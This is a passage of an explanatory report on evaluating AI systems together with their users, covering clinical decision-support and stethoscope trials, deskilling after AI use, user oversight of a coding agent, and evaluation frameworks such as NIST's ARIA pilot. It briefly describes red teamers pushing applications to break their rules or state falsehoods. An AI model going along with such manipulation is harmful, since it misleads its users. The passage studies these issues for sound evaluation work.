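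From March, AI Consult prevented about one diagnostic error in every 18 visits and one treatment error in every 14. Together with the percentages in the table, these rates imply that diagnostic errors fell from about 35% of visits to 29%, and treatment errors from about 57% to 49%. Visits took longer in the AI group, with a median of 16.4 minutes compared with 13.0 in the other group.

The physicians judged only what officers had written down, and AI Consult encouraged longer notes, which may make the same care look better. Pairs of physicians also agreed only modestly on which visits contained an error (kappa between 0.22 and 0.29), although such disagreement would normally hide a difference between the groups rather than create one.

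Physicians found 12.7% fewer treatment errors in the AI group, while GPT-4.1 found 21.5% fewer when it rated the records. The paper acknowledges that officers may have learned to write notes that satisfy a language model. The left-in-red rate has the same weakness, since an officer can sometimes clear an alert by changing the notes without changing the care.

OpenAI makes the model that AI Consult uses. It also funded the study, selected the physicians, took part in the analysis and advised on the tool's development. Several of its staff are authors. Random assignment and blinded ratings limit how much OpenAI's involvement could have biased the results, but an independent trial was still needed.

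The study also found no clear benefit to patients. Eight days after the visit, 3.8% of patients in the AI group said they were not feeling better, compared with 4.3% in the other group. This difference could be due to chance, and about 60% of patients didn't answer the follow-up call. What patients do after a visit can be a poor guide to the quality of care. Patients who received inappropriate medicines were less likely to seek care elsewhere than those who received only appropriate ones (7.9% against 12.3%), perhaps because they got the medicines they wanted.

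### The randomised trial of patient outcomes

The ratings in the quality study are process measures, which record what clinicians do rather than what happens to patients. *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care* (Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues, 2026) reports a trial designed around a patient outcome. The Gates Foundation paid for the trial. OpenAI had given Penda computing credits and technical advice but had no role in the trial.

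Between April and July 2025, the researchers randomly assigned 103 clinical officers to work with or without AI Consult, and enrolled 9,691 of their patients. The main outcome was treatment failure within 14 days, which included returning with unresolved symptoms, needing emergency care, and dying. It also included missed diagnoses and inappropriate prescriptions, so it partly measured the process of care. Researchers phoned patients after 3 and 14 days, and physicians who didn't know which group a patient was in decided which cases counted as failures.

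| Measure | Adjusted odds ratio (95% interval) | Favours AI if |
|---|---|---|
| Appropriate diagnosis in the notes | 1.74 (1.28 to 2.36) | above 1 |
| Comprehensive notes | 1.68 (1.24 to 2.27) | above 1 |
| Appropriate treatment plan in the notes | 1.71 (1.25 to 2.34) | above 1 |
| Correct use of antibiotics | 0.86 (0.48 to 1.55) | above 1 |
| Treatment started for new high blood pressure | 0.68 (0.37 to 1.23) | above 1 |
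| Treatment failure | 0.77 (0.55 to 1.08) | below 1 |
| Hospitalisation or death | 0.77 (0.30 to 1.94) | below 1 |

Experts rated the AI group's notes and plans as clearly better, but the trial found no improvement in specific actions such as prescribing antibiotics correctly or starting treatment for high blood pressure. Those comparisons involved only about 300 patients each, so they could easily have missed a real improvement. Spending on antibiotics fell by $0.15 per patient, more than the $0.04 the model cost to run, though the running cost leaves out building and maintaining the system.

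Several things may have reduced the difference between the groups. The trial added no incentives to use the tool, and Penda's standard of care was already relatively high. The trial also began four days after the quality study ended, so some officers in the control group had probably just spent weeks using AI Consult and may have learned from its alerts.

### Why the crude and adjusted results disagree

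Treatment failed for 102 of 4,693 patients in the AI group (2.2%) and 94 of 4,654 in the control group (2.0%). These crude figures slightly favour the control group, but the odds ratio adjusted for differences between clinics and between officers is 0.77, which favours AI.

In an invented example, AI reduces treatment failure by a quarter at two clinics, A and B, but Clinic B has sicker patients.

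| | Failures without AI | Failures with AI |
|---|---|---|
| Clinic A | 30 of 3,000 (1%) | 15 of 2,000 (0.75%) |
| Clinic B | 40 of 1,000 (4%) | 60 of 2,000 (3%) |
| Both clinics | 70 of 4,000 (1.75%) | 75 of 4,000 (1.9%) |

AI does better at each clinic but worse overall because half of the AI patients and only a quarter of the others come from the clinic with sicker patients. Statisticians call this Simpson's paradox.

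In the real trial, the split between AI and control patients also varied by clinic. Zimmerman had 1,088 patients in the AI group and 401 in the control group, while Pipeline had 90 and 585. Random assignment didn't prevent this because the researchers assigned officers rather than patients, and each clinic had only about six officers. If failures were more common at clinics with a larger share of AI patients, the crude comparison would make AI look worse than it was. The paper doesn't give failure rates for each clinic, so this explanation is plausible but not established. A few officers with unusually many failures could have had a similar effect.

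The adjusted figure, which was the trial's main analysis, is the better estimate. But it could be due to chance, and it depends on a statistical model, whereas the crude figure is a simple count. The estimates for individual clinics favoured AI at 14 of the 16, but this is weaker support than it sounds because the estimation method pulls each clinic's result towards the average.

### How a rare outcome limits a trial

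When an outcome is rare, a trial's precision depends mainly on how many times it occurs. With a failures in one group and b in the other, the standard error of the logarithm of the odds ratio is roughly

SE = √[D × (1/a + 1/b)].

D is the design effect, which allows for the fact that patients of the same officer tend to have similar results. The trial's planners assumed D = 1.5. With 102 and 94 failures, SE is about 0.175. Dividing and multiplying the odds ratio by e^(1.96 × 0.175), which is 1.41, gives a 95% interval of 0.55 to 1.09, almost exactly the published one. The thousands of patients who recovered normally added very little precision.

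For an 80% chance of detecting a fall in the failure rate from p₁ to p₂, each group needs about

n = D × 7.84 × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)².

| Failure rate falls from 2% to | Patients needed in total |
|---|---|
| 1% | 7,000 |
| 1.5% | 32,000 |
| 1.75% | 138,000 |

Agweyu and colleagues planned to detect a fall in the failure rate from 2% to 1%, and set a target of 9,000 patients to allow for losses. They attribute the limited precision partly to a lower failure rate than expected, but the control group's rate was 2%, as planned. The problem was their assumption that AI might halve that rate.

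The quality study suggests that a much smaller effect was likely. Suppose every treatment failure results from a treatment error, and AI prevents the errors that lead to failure as often as other errors. Reducing errors by 13% would then reduce failures by 13%, from 2% to about 1.75%. The effect would be smaller if some treatments fail even with perfect care, and larger if the alerts are especially good at preventing harmful errors. A trial of this size had little chance of detecting an effect in this range.

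Missing patients also matter more when outcomes are rare. The researchers lost track of 61 patients in the AI group and 29 in the control group. The difference of 32 is tiny compared with the number enrolled, but it is equal to about a third of the number of failures in either group.

The trial's estimate of AI Consult's effect ranges from 13 fewer failures per 1,000 patients to one more. A large benefit is unlikely but a small one is possible, so the trial doesn't show that AI Consult has no effect on patients.

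### What officers did with 1,000 red alerts

The trial's expert panel also reviewed 1,000 pieces of advice that came with red alerts. It rated 918 (92%) as definitely or mostly safe and appropriate, and 42 as unsafe or inappropriate to some degree. Officers followed the advice fully in 195 cases (19.5%), partly in 573 and not at all in 232. The panel considered the officer's response to the advice unjustified in 716 cases (71.6%).

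The officers completely refused the advice in the alerts only 232 times, so at least 484 of the 716 unjustified decisions came from officers who had followed it at least partly. A common problem was probably that they made only some of the recommended changes.

The experts may not always have known why. A patient might have been unable to pay for a test, or a medicine might have been out of stock. But such reasons seem unlikely to explain most of the 716 cases, since the experts were family physicians with at least ten years' experience in Kenya.

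This is the opposite of automation bias, because the advice was usually good and officers used too little of it. Alert fatigue is one possible cause, but the figures can't confirm it. Officers may also have disagreed with the advice, run out of time or received it too late. Researchers could test for fatigue by checking whether officers were less likely to follow an alert the more alerts they had already seen that day. Anthropic's test of permission requests found a decline of this kind within a single session.

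The panel reviewed only red alerts, so its ratings don't cover errors that AI Consult failed to flag. The quality study suggests there were many. Physicians found treatment errors in 68% of visits whose last treatment check was red, but also in 34% of those whose last check was green.

### AI stethoscopes in British general practice

AI Consult ran in every visit, whereas the TRICORDER trial, published in *The Lancet* in early 2026, tested a stethoscope that doctors had to decide to use. The stethoscope had algorithms for detecting heart failure, irregular heart rhythms and heart valve disease. According to Hinze, in *Use of AI-enabled stethoscopes in primary care examined*, the researchers randomly assigned 96 general practices with 701,933 patients to receive the stethoscopes, and 109 practices with 851,242 patients to continue as usual.

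Medcalf reports in *AI-enabled stethoscopes show promise for improving diagnosis of cardiovascular conditions* that the practices with the stethoscope diagnosed 1,342 new cases of heart failure over the year and the others diagnosed 1,984. In the trial's main analysis, the rate of diagnosis with the stethoscope was 0.94 times the usual rate (0.86 to 1.02), so the device did not significantly increase diagnoses.

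Doctors rarely used the device. They carried out nearly 13,000 examinations, fewer than two for every 100 registered patients. Pillay's *The Algorithm Is Not Enough!* reports that the researchers had trained 972 staff, which works out at about one examination per trained person per month. Nearly 40% of practices had stopped using the device by the twelfth month, and five practices made 34% of all recordings. The device wasn't connected to the practices' record systems, so staff had to enter the results by hand. When asked what would help most, they ranked a connection to patient records above being paid to use the device.

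Patients whom doctors examined with the stethoscope were 2.33 times as likely to receive a diagnosis of heart failure as similar patients in the other practices (1.28 to 4.26). News reports in August 2025, based on a conference presentation, led with this comparison. The biostatistician Thomas Lumley explains in StatsChat's *Waiting for the details* (2026) that the comparison is no longer randomised. Chance determined which practices got the stethoscope, but doctors chose which patients to examine with it.

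A doctor is more likely to use a heart-testing device when a patient is breathless or has swollen ankles, and such patients are more likely to have heart failure whether or not anyone uses it. The researchers matched patients on information in their records, but matching can't fully account for a suspicion the doctor never wrote down. They could include only about half of the examined patients, because they lacked the information to link the rest to their records.

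The two results can be checked against each other. If s is the share of heart failure diagnoses that would have come from the examined patients anyway, and R is the device's true effect on them, then diagnoses across all the practices should change by a factor of

1 + s(R − 1).

The examined patients made up at most about 2% of those registered, but were probably at higher risk than average. If they would otherwise have accounted for 5% of diagnoses and R is 2.33, total diagnoses should rise by almost 7%, but the main analysis makes a rise above 2% unlikely. An R close to 1.28, the bottom of its interval, would fit much better. So some of the apparent doubling was probably due to which patients doctors chose to examine.

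This also weakens the claim that the device worked well and that only low use limited its effect. According to a reader's comment on StatsChat, the paper reports that the stethoscope's sensitivity was only 20–40%, with specificity above 90%. Low use would have kept the overall effect small however good the device was, so the trial can't show how much doctors would have gained by using it regularly.

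Pillay contrasts TRICORDER with EAGLE, a US trial in which AI looked for a weak heart in electrocardiograms doctors had already ordered. The result appeared automatically in the patient's record with a recommendation for a heart scan. Nearly all the doctors used it, and they detected more disease. The two trials tested different devices in different health systems, so fit with the workflow may not be the only reason their results differed. But Penda made a similar change when it replaced its button with automatic checks.

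### Which measure supports which claim

A claim that AI Consult gives good advice needs a measure of the advice itself, and the panel's ratings support that claim for red alerts. Showing that the tool helps clinicians make fewer errors requires a process measure that compares clinicians with and without it. Both Penda studies support this second claim, as far as experts can judge from written records. Neither study shows that patients recover better, which only an outcome measure could show directly.

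A tool's safety has to be assessed separately. In the trial, the experts attributed no serious harm to AI Consult, but with 4,693 patients in the AI group, the true rate of such harm could still be as high as about one in 1,600. Agweyu and colleagues call the tool safe in their summary but acknowledge in the discussion that the trial was too small to rule out rare harms.

TRICORDER's main measure, the number of heart failure diagnoses, is a process measure, because more diagnoses are useful only if they are correct and lead to earlier treatment. The trial's published protocol, *Triple cardiovascular disease detection with an artificial intelligence-enabled stethoscope (TRICORDER)*, also included a comparison of how many patients were first diagnosed through a hospital admission. That is closer to an outcome measure, since the device was meant to find heart disease before it became an emergency.

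A process measure can be enough when earlier research has shown that the process helps patients. Giving oxygen to a child with dangerously low blood oxygen has this proven benefit, but writing longer notes does not. If officers gave oxygen to 70% of these children without AI and 80% with AI, a study could detect the improvement with about 600 children, before allowing for clustering. Clinics would have to screen many more patients to find these children, but the study wouldn't need to wait for enough deaths to compare.

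## How people's skills and habits change with use

The two Penda studies each lasted about three months. Over longer periods, people who work with an AI lose practice at some tasks, learn from its feedback, adjust how much they trust it and develop shortcuts. A test of how well they work with the AI can therefore go out of date even if the model stays the same.

In the hypothetical office with the 85% model, the team was right 89.8% of the time. Suppose that a year later staff keep 98% of the model's right answers instead of 95%, but correct only 30% of its wrong ones instead of 60%. The team's accuracy falls to 0.85 × 0.98 + 0.15 × 0.30 = 87.8%, although the model is as accurate as before.

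The baseline can change too. If people get worse at working alone, the measured uplift grows even though nobody does better with the AI.

### Colonoscopies in Poland

In a colonoscopy, a doctor uses a camera to check the bowel for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. The adenoma detection rate is the share of examinations that find at least one. Doctors with higher rates prevent more cancers. AI tools can help by marking suspicious areas on the screen during the examination.

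Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025), in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, studied four Polish centres that introduced an AI tool for colonoscopy in late 2021. As part of a trial, the tool then switched on or off automatically depending on the date. They compared examinations done without AI in the three months or so before the tool was introduced with those done without it in the three months after. The 19 doctors had each done more than 2,000 colonoscopies.

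| | Examinations | Found an adenoma |
|---|---|---|
| Before the AI's introduction | 795 | 28.4% |
| Afterwards, with the AI off | 648 | 22.4% |
| Afterwards, with the AI on | 734 | 25.3% |

Detection without AI fell by 6.0 percentage points (95% interval 1.6 to 10.5), and the fall remained significant after adjustment for patients' age and sex. Comparing only the last two rows would suggest that AI raised detection by 2.9 points, but detection with AI was 3.1 points lower than in the first row. Each of these differences could be due to chance, but they show how much the choice of baseline matters. Budzyń and colleagues suggest that some of the benefit in earlier trials of AI may have come from a similar decline in the comparison group.

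The study can't establish that AI caused the decline, because it included no centres that went without AI over the same winter. Poland suspended its colonoscopy screening programme on 1 January 2022, and the centres used the free capacity to take more patients from their waiting lists. The number of examinations rose from 795 to 1,382. Busier doctors may have looked less carefully, but the researchers had no data on how long each examination took. The patients also differed, though not always in ways that would explain the fall. For example, more of the later patients were men, who have adenomas more often.

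Part of the decline may be regression to the mean, the tendency of unusually high figures to be followed by more ordinary ones. Rates fell most at the two centres where they were highest initially. Five female doctors, whose combined rate dropped from 37.5% to 22.4%, account for about two-thirds of the overall decline. The rate for the 14 male doctors fell only from 25.2% to 22.4%, which could be due to chance.

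If AI was the cause, the doctors probably hadn't forgotten what an adenoma looks like, since they averaged 27.6 years of experience and the follow-up lasted only three months. Budzyń and colleagues think doctors who get used to AI may become less motivated and less focused when they work without it. Such a change of habit might be easier to reverse than a loss of knowledge.

### What happened after Norwegian doctors stopped using AI

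The review *Augmentation or erosion* searched for evidence that clinicians lose skills after using AI, and found direct evidence only in the Polish study. A Norwegian trial, *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026), has since produced a different result. It followed 13 doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies before they used AI, while they used it, and after the researchers took it away. The trial measured how often doctors found a polyp of at least 5 mm.

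| | Before AI | With AI | After AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seven less experienced doctors | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |
| Six experienced doctors | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |

AI helped the less experienced doctors find polyps while they had it. Neither they nor the more experienced doctors found polyps at a significantly different rate after using AI than before. The less experienced doctors' apparent improvement almost vanished once the researchers accounted for differences between the doctors. The three doctors who did the fewest examinations in the last phase had found polyps least often at the start.

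Both studies may be right. The Polish doctors were still using AI on other days, whereas the Norwegians had stopped. Pedersen and colleagues suggest that any loss of skill may disappear once doctors stop using AI. The experienced Norwegians also got no measurable benefit from the AI, so they may never have relied on it much.

But the Norwegian trial doesn't rule out a lasting loss. For experienced doctors, the interval around the result includes a fall from 28.3% to about 23%, nearly as large as the fall in Poland. The less experienced doctors were also still learning, which could have hidden some loss. Pedersen and colleagues raise the same problem with a three-year study by Okumura and colleagues, in which detection without AI held steady after AI was introduced.

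### Learning to program with AI

The doctors already had the skill, but someone who uses AI from the start may never acquire it. Shen and Tamkin (2026), in *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, tested this in a randomised experiment for Anthropic with 52 programmers who knew the programming language Python but had never used Trio, a library for running several operations at once. They had up to 35 minutes to complete two tasks with Trio. All of them could search the web, and half could also use an assistant running on GPT-4o, which could write the complete solution. Everyone then took a quiz on Trio without AI.

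The programmers who had used AI scored lower (p = 0.01). Anthropic's summary gives their average as 50%, compared with 67% for the other group. The paper also gives the difference as 17%, but the gap it reports is 4.15 points out of 27, or about 15 percentage points. The AI group finished about two minutes sooner, a difference that could be due to chance.

The gap in quiz scores was largest on questions about finding errors in code. The typical programmer without AI ran into three errors during the tasks, compared with one in the AI group, and had to work out how to fix them. Some of those errors came from misunderstanding concepts the quiz tested.

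Shen and Tamkin watched the screen recordings and sorted the AI users into six groups by how they had used the assistant.

| Way of using AI | People | Average time (minutes) | Quiz score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Had AI write code, then asked questions to understand it | 2 | 24 | 86% |
| Asked for code and explanations together | 3 | 24 | 68% |
| Asked only about concepts and wrote the code themselves | 7 | 22 | 65% |
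| Had AI write everything | 4 | 19.5 | 39% |
| Began with questions, then had AI write everything | 4 | 22 | 35% |
| Repeatedly had AI fix or check their code | 4 | 31 | 24% |

People who asked the AI about concepts scored about as well on the quiz as those without AI, and they worked almost as fast as anyone. Typing out the AI's code by hand instead of pasting it made no notable difference to scores, so the benefit probably came from the effort to understand the code.

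These groups are very small, and people chose how to use the assistant, so those who asked about concepts may simply have been keener to learn. Anthropic therefore says the patterns don't establish cause and effect. The quiz also came straight after the tasks, so it didn't measure what people would remember or learn over months of work.

*How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development* reports a similar result for a different kind of task. In this 2026 experiment, people solved logic puzzles without AI, then with AI available on request, then without it again. Those who had asked for help did worse once it was gone, and people asked for help more often when they had to give up less to get it.

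### An accounting firm that forgot how to do its work

While its software is working, a firm may not notice that its staff lack skills. Rinta-Kahila, Penttinen and colleagues (2023), in *The Vicious Circles of Skill Erosion*, describe a northern European accounting firm that used a specialised program to manage its clients' fixed assets, such as buildings and machines. These assets lose value over time, and the firm had to track differences between the loss recorded in the accounts and the loss recorded on the tax forms. The program did the calculations, incorporated changes in the law and produced finished tax reports.

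The program worked so well that the accountants stopped examining its reports before submitting them. When the tax agency asked a question, one accountant pasted in the answer that the program suggested. The program could explain its calculations, but the accountants rarely looked at the explanations. The firm sent one person to outside training and expected that person to teach the others. One of them recalled losing interest during the sessions.

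After seven years, managers replaced the program with a general accounting system to simplify the firm's software. They didn't realise how much the accountants had come to depend on it. The trained specialist left soon afterwards. Some months later, clients and the tax agency began asking about figures that didn't match. The accountants hadn't known that the old program recorded the differences between the accounts and the tax forms, so nobody had recorded them after it was replaced. The firm had to ask the program's supplier to find and correct the errors.

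The reports were correct throughout those seven years, so checking them would not have revealed the problem. The firm could have found it by asking an accountant to explain a figure. When the head of the unit eventually did so, the accountant answered that the figure came from the program's report.

The accountants recovered by studying the rules, working through old cases and attending compulsory training, and by mid-2017 their skills were clearly improving. The evidence comes from interviews held afterwards, and only four interviewees had experienced the loss themselves. Two of them had joined the department around the time the program arrived, so they had probably never learned the harder parts of the work, much like the programmers who let AI write everything.

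### Trust, shortcuts and feedback

Experience with an AI changes how people supervise it, as well as what they can do without it. According to The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else*, new users of Claude Code let it act without asking for approval in about 20% of sessions, and experienced users do so more often. But experienced users also interrupt it more often. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) reports that people with around 10 sessions of experience interrupt Claude in 5% of turns, while more experienced users do so in around 9%.

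Anthropic interprets this as a change of strategy, from approving each action to letting the agent work and stepping in when necessary. That is plausible, and the new strategy may be a better use of attention than approving dozens of harmless commands. However, the figures don't show whether experienced users interrupt at the right moments. Experienced users may also give the agent harder tasks, which need more correction. A test of new users would provide little evidence of how they will approve actions or step in a few months later.

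Feedback can also teach people to make fewer mistakes. At Penda, clinical officers who saw AI Consult's alerts gradually triggered fewer red alerts on the first check, before the tool had given any advice on that patient. Some may only have learned to write notes that the model was less likely to flag, but others had probably learned to avoid the mistakes. AI Consult left the corrections to the officers. The programmers who had AI fix their code also got feedback, but they could move on without understanding what had been wrong.

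### When lost skill matters

Many skills can safely disappear. Rinta-Kahila and colleagues give the examples of handwriting, which typing has largely replaced, and changing gears by hand, which drivers of automatic cars don't need to do. Practising an obsolete skill takes time that people could spend on something more useful.

A skill still matters if someone needs it to catch the AI's errors or to take over when the AI fails. Bainbridge and, more recently, Mitchell and colleagues warned that relying on automation can weaken these skills. The accounting firm's accountants were legally responsible for figures they could no longer check, and the firm depended on its supplier to correct them, so removing a program that worked was arguably not its only mistake.

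An expert quoted by the Science Media Centre warns that a biased AI could repeat its mistakes on a massive scale if nobody supervises it. The expert is replying to the argument for accepting doctors' loss of skill in colonoscopy, summarised as "who cares if more cancer is identified". That argument also depends on doctors finding more with AI than they did before they had it. In Poland, detection with AI was no higher than it had been without AI a few months earlier.

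Suppose AI raises detection by g points above the original rate when it is on, and lowers it by l points when it is off. If doctors use AI in a share q of examinations, average detection improves only when

q × g > (1 − q) × l, or q > l / (g + l).

Budzyń and colleagues cite an analysis of 20 trials in which AI raised detection by 8.1 points. If detection with AI stayed 8.1 points above the original rate, and detection without AI fell 6 points below it, doctors would have to use AI in more than 43% of examinations for overall detection to rise. A clinic that always has AI available could accept the loss more easily than one where doctors also work at a hospital without it. This calculation includes only detection, so it leaves out the value of a doctor who can tell when the AI has stopped working properly.

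### Measuring the same people again

*Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* (2026) points out that AI usage data can cover huge numbers of users but don't show what those users are learning, while controlled experiments can measure learning but only on a small scale. Finished work is also a poor guide to skill. Yao (2026), in *When the Scaffold Stays On*, followed 10,419 competitive programmers and argues that people who have acquired very different skills can produce the same work with AI. Supervised, in-person contests that ban AI can help reveal these differences in skill.

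An organisation should measure people's unaided performance before it introduces an AI, then measure their performance both with and without the AI at intervals, for example after three months, after a year and whenever the software changes. It should also repeat any test of how many of the AI's errors people catch, because their ability to catch errors can decline while their ordinary work still looks good.

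A comparison group that hasn't yet received the AI helps to separate its effect from everything else that changes over time:

effect of AI = (after − before, with AI introduced) − (after − before, without it).

If unaided detection falls from 28% to 22% at clinics that introduce AI, and from 28% to 25% at similar clinics that don't, the estimated effect of introducing AI is a fall of 3 percentage points, not 6. Budzyń and colleagues call for randomised crossover trials, in which each doctor would work with and without AI in a random order. Each period would need to be long enough for habits to form or fade.

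Loss of skill is harder to measure in individual doctors. Reliably detecting a fall from 28.4% to 22.4% takes about 820 examinations in each period, even before allowing for similarities between one doctor's patients. The Polish doctors each averaged only about 40 unaided examinations per period. A clinic that wants to know whether a particular doctor has lost skill would do better to test the doctor on recorded examinations with known adenomas, using new recordings of similar difficulty each time.

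Tests without AI also need supervision. In the first pilot of Shen and Tamkin's experiment, 35% of the participants who weren't supposed to use AI used it anyway.

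## How to assess a system with its users

Retesting people's skills is one part of an assessment that starts before anyone uses the AI and continues for as long as people rely on it. The early steps are quick and can show that a system won't work, but it takes longer to show that it improves results.

### Seven steps

| Step | What it can show | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Specify the context of use | Who will use the system, for what, and what counts as success or harm | Whether people will use it that way |
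| Analyse the tasks | When the AI's output would arrive and what people need to check it | How people will behave |
| Watch early users | Problems with the interface and the workflow | How common those problems are |
| Simulate use with planted errors | How many known errors people catch | Whether they do as well in real work |
| Run the system silently | Accuracy and speed on current cases | How people respond to the output |
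| Run a controlled trial | Whether results are better than under current practice | Rare harms and slow changes |
| Monitor after release | Changes in results, cases or users | What would have happened without the AI |

A task analysis breaks a job into steps and records who does each step, what information they need and how long it takes. It would have been enough to stop the purchase of the X-ray model in the first example, because it would have shown that doctors started treatment before the model's results arrived.

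Watching a few early users is usually enough to find a common problem. If a problem affects a share s of users, the chance of seeing it at least once in n users is 1 − (1 − s)ⁿ. Five users give an 83% chance of seeing a problem that affects 30% of people, but only a 23% chance of seeing one that affects 5%. Simulated users are a poor substitute, since in the trial of medical chatbots, tests with them failed to identify the scenarios that real people found hard.

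A planted-error test puts known mistakes into the AI's output and measures how many reviewers catch. The mistakes should be of kinds the AI makes, and about as rare as in normal work, because people miss a larger share of errors when errors are rare. Evaluators also need to count the correct outputs that reviewers reject, since someone who rejects everything catches every error. To protect the public, evaluators can use fictional cases or remove the errors before anyone acts on them.

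In a silent run, the AI processes current cases but nobody sees its output, as in the study that checked Epic's sepsis scores against three definitions of sepsis. A silent run at full volume can also reveal slowdowns like the one Penda had under heavy use.

### Turning concerns into measurements

Managers, staff and the public usually express their concerns in general terms, such as "people will rely on it too much". Holmes, Lacerda and Schwartz (2026), in *Making AI Evaluation Deployment-Relevant Through Context Specification*, propose a way to turn such concerns into something evaluators can measure. Their process, context specification, has three main activities:

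- Collect concerns from the people who will decide on the system, use it or feel its effects, through interviews, workshops and documents.
- Group the concerns and define each one as a construct, meaning a property that evaluators can't observe directly but can measure through signs of it.
- Link each construct to those signs, called indicators, and describe how the system could bring them about.

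The paper's example is a rail company that wants an AI to rank applicants for jobs controlling train operations, with a chatbot that answers recruiters' questions about them. One concern, defined as the construct "over-reliance", is that employees will rely on the tool too much and lose important skills. Recruiters under time pressure might accept the top-ranked candidates by default, or let the chatbot's summary shape how they read an application. Evaluators would need to know how often recruiters override the ranking, in which direction, and whether they read the summary or the application first.

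The result is a document called a Context Brief, which also lists what remains uncertain and which questions require observing real work. Language models can help by summarising policies and records, but Holmes and colleagues think evaluators usually have to talk to staff to learn about time pressure and informal workarounds.

The rail company is hypothetical, and the paper provides no evidence that organisations make better decisions after writing a Context Brief. It also says that many organisations lack the necessary skills and records, and that internal politics can limit what people will say. For example, a recruiter may not admit to skipping applications if a manager will read the answer.

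*CIRCLE* (Schwartz, Westling and colleagues, 2027) divides evaluation into six stages: specifying the context, designing the evaluation, carrying it out, analysing the data, explaining the findings to the people who need them, and monitoring. Each stage produces a document that the next one uses, so anyone can trace a published figure back to the concern behind it. In the paper's example, a school worries that teachers will rely too much on a chatbot, so evaluators record how often teachers check the quizzes it writes. The plan also includes recruiting people who don't use AI, because a system can affect them too.

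Few organisations could afford to do all of this alone. The Forum for Real-World AI Measurement and Evaluation (FRAME), based at Virginia State University, plans to share the cost. *Real-World AI Evaluation* (Schwartz and Waters, 2026) describes a "testing sandbox" in which thousands of people would work remotely through realistic tasks with commercial AI systems, while a script runs the same tasks without them. The software would log whether people used or ignored the AI, overrode its recommendations or went back to their old way of working. A "metrics hub" would then publish indicators in six categories: use, patterns of interaction, access for different groups, signs of harm, value to organisations, and effects on culture and society.

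Comparing people's results with a script's on the same tasks is a good way to measure the gap between a model metric and results in use. But a remote panel can't reproduce the deadlines, colleagues and record system of a particular workplace. A benefits office could use FRAME's results to choose between products, but it would still have to test the chosen one with its own staff.

All three are still proposals. The classroom case in CIRCLE is an illustration, and FRAME's infrastructure was still in development when the paper appeared. Reva Schwartz is an author of all three, so they are not independent. She also founded NIST's ARIA programme, which has tried part of this approach on real applications.

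### NIST's ARIA pilot

NIST's *ARIA Pilot Evaluation Plan* (2024) sets out three levels of testing. Model testing uses fixed prompts to confirm what an application can do. In red teaming, people try to make it break its rules. Field testing examines how people engage with it in regular use. *Assessing Risks and Impacts of AI (ARIA)* (Amironesei, Godil and colleagues, 2025) reports on the pilot, for which five organisations submitted seven applications.

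The three tasks were harmless substitutes for riskier ones. Red teamers tried to make a television guide reveal spoilers, which stood in for private or dangerous information. They tried to make a meal planner ignore dietary restrictions, which stood in for harmful bias and other risks of personalised AI. They also tried to make a travel planner called Pathfinder confidently state falsehoods, such as driving directions from San Diego to Honolulu.

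Seven annotators labelled 508 conversations, and the testers filled in questionnaires. In an initial set of labels, the annotators had to decide 741 times whether an application had broken its rules, and in 111 cases (15%) they couldn't tell.

Greenberg, Hall and colleagues (2025), in *Branching Out*, explain how the labels and answers become scores. Evaluators convert each one to the pilot's 0-to-10 risk scale and combine them in stages. The meal planner shows how this works:

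- In model testing, the annotators' labels averaged 9.00, 7.00, 5.33, 4.24 and 5.95 on five questions. The mean of these is 6.30.
- In field testing, the annotators' labels averaged 3.56, and the median of the users' questionnaire scores was 2.03. The mean of these two is 2.80.
- In red teaming, the same kind of calculation gave 3.39.
- The overall score is the highest of the three, 6.30.

| Application | Model testing | Red teaming | Field testing | Overall |
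|---|---|---|---|---|
| Travel planner | 0.72 | 2.88 | 2.36 | 2.88 |
| Television guide | 2.29 | 3.55 | 4.29 | 4.29 |
| Meal planner | 6.30 | 3.39 | 2.80 | 6.30 |

Each application got its worst score at a different level of testing, so testing at only one level would not have found the largest risk in all three. Using the highest score as the overall score keeps a serious problem from disappearing in an average, but it also gives a lot of weight to small samples. The meal planner's 6.30 comes from a script of only eight prompts. If NIST had averaged the three levels, the meal planner's overall score would have been 4.16.

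Users and annotators could also disagree. The typical user of the television guide strongly disagreed that it had revealed spoilers, which gave it a risk score of 0, while the annotators scored its rule-breaking in the same sessions at 3.26. Part of this gap may be because the annotators also counted it as a violation when the guide withheld information it was allowed to give. Someone who hasn't seen a series may also not recognise a spoiler.

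The pilot mainly showed that evaluators can combine such different kinds of evidence in one score and still trace the score back to its sources. Greenberg and colleagues also found some recurring problems, including unnatural dialogue and unnecessary information. Their scores for the three applications draw on 196 sessions and the answers of only 19 field testers and 51 red teamers. The scores have no margins of error yet, so NIST warns against comparing the applications. The scores also don't show whether an application is good enough to release, since NIST doesn't set thresholds, according to its *ARIA Program Companion Document*.

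More fundamentally, the pilot had no comparison group, so it can't show whether people planned better meals with the application than they would have with a cookbook. The questionnaire also measured how likely people said they were to cook the recommended meal, not what they ate.

### Testing in defence and drug development

The US Department of Defense (DoD) has long tested equipment together with the people who operate it, which it calls human-systems integration. In April 2024 it issued non-binding guidance on how to test human-systems integration in systems that use AI. A manual from DoD (2024), which took effect that December, has more force. It sets policy, assigns responsibilities and provides procedures for the operational testing of AI-enabled systems. Operational testing checks how equipment performs with its intended users in realistic conditions.

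Operational testing comes late, when changes are expensive. DoD's *DT&E of AI-Enabled Systems* (2025), a guidebook on testing during development, therefore calls early tests of human-systems integration and calibrated trust "critical to avoid costly rework". Trust is calibrated when people's reliance on a system matches how reliable it is. Early test results can still change both the design and the plan for how troops will use the system.

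Drug companies have a similar problem with AI agents, which can reach a plausible answer through bad steps. *VITAL* (Burugupalli, Matos-Filipe and colleagues, 2026) proposes a framework for testing agents that help plan and run clinical trials. It requires companies to state the context of use and then rate the risk by how independently the agent acts, how easily people can reverse and trace its actions, and how much it could affect patients, with more evidence required when the risk is higher.

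The VITAL framework requires a company to rate a system's underlying risk as if no employee would check its output, and then to test whether the check works. Its developers, who include staff of AstraZeneca, NVIDIA and the research company IQVIA, applied it to four kinds of work, such as choosing hospitals for a clinical trial. They say others still need to establish whether different assessors would reach the same conclusions with it.

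### What to measure

| Property | Measure |
|---|---|
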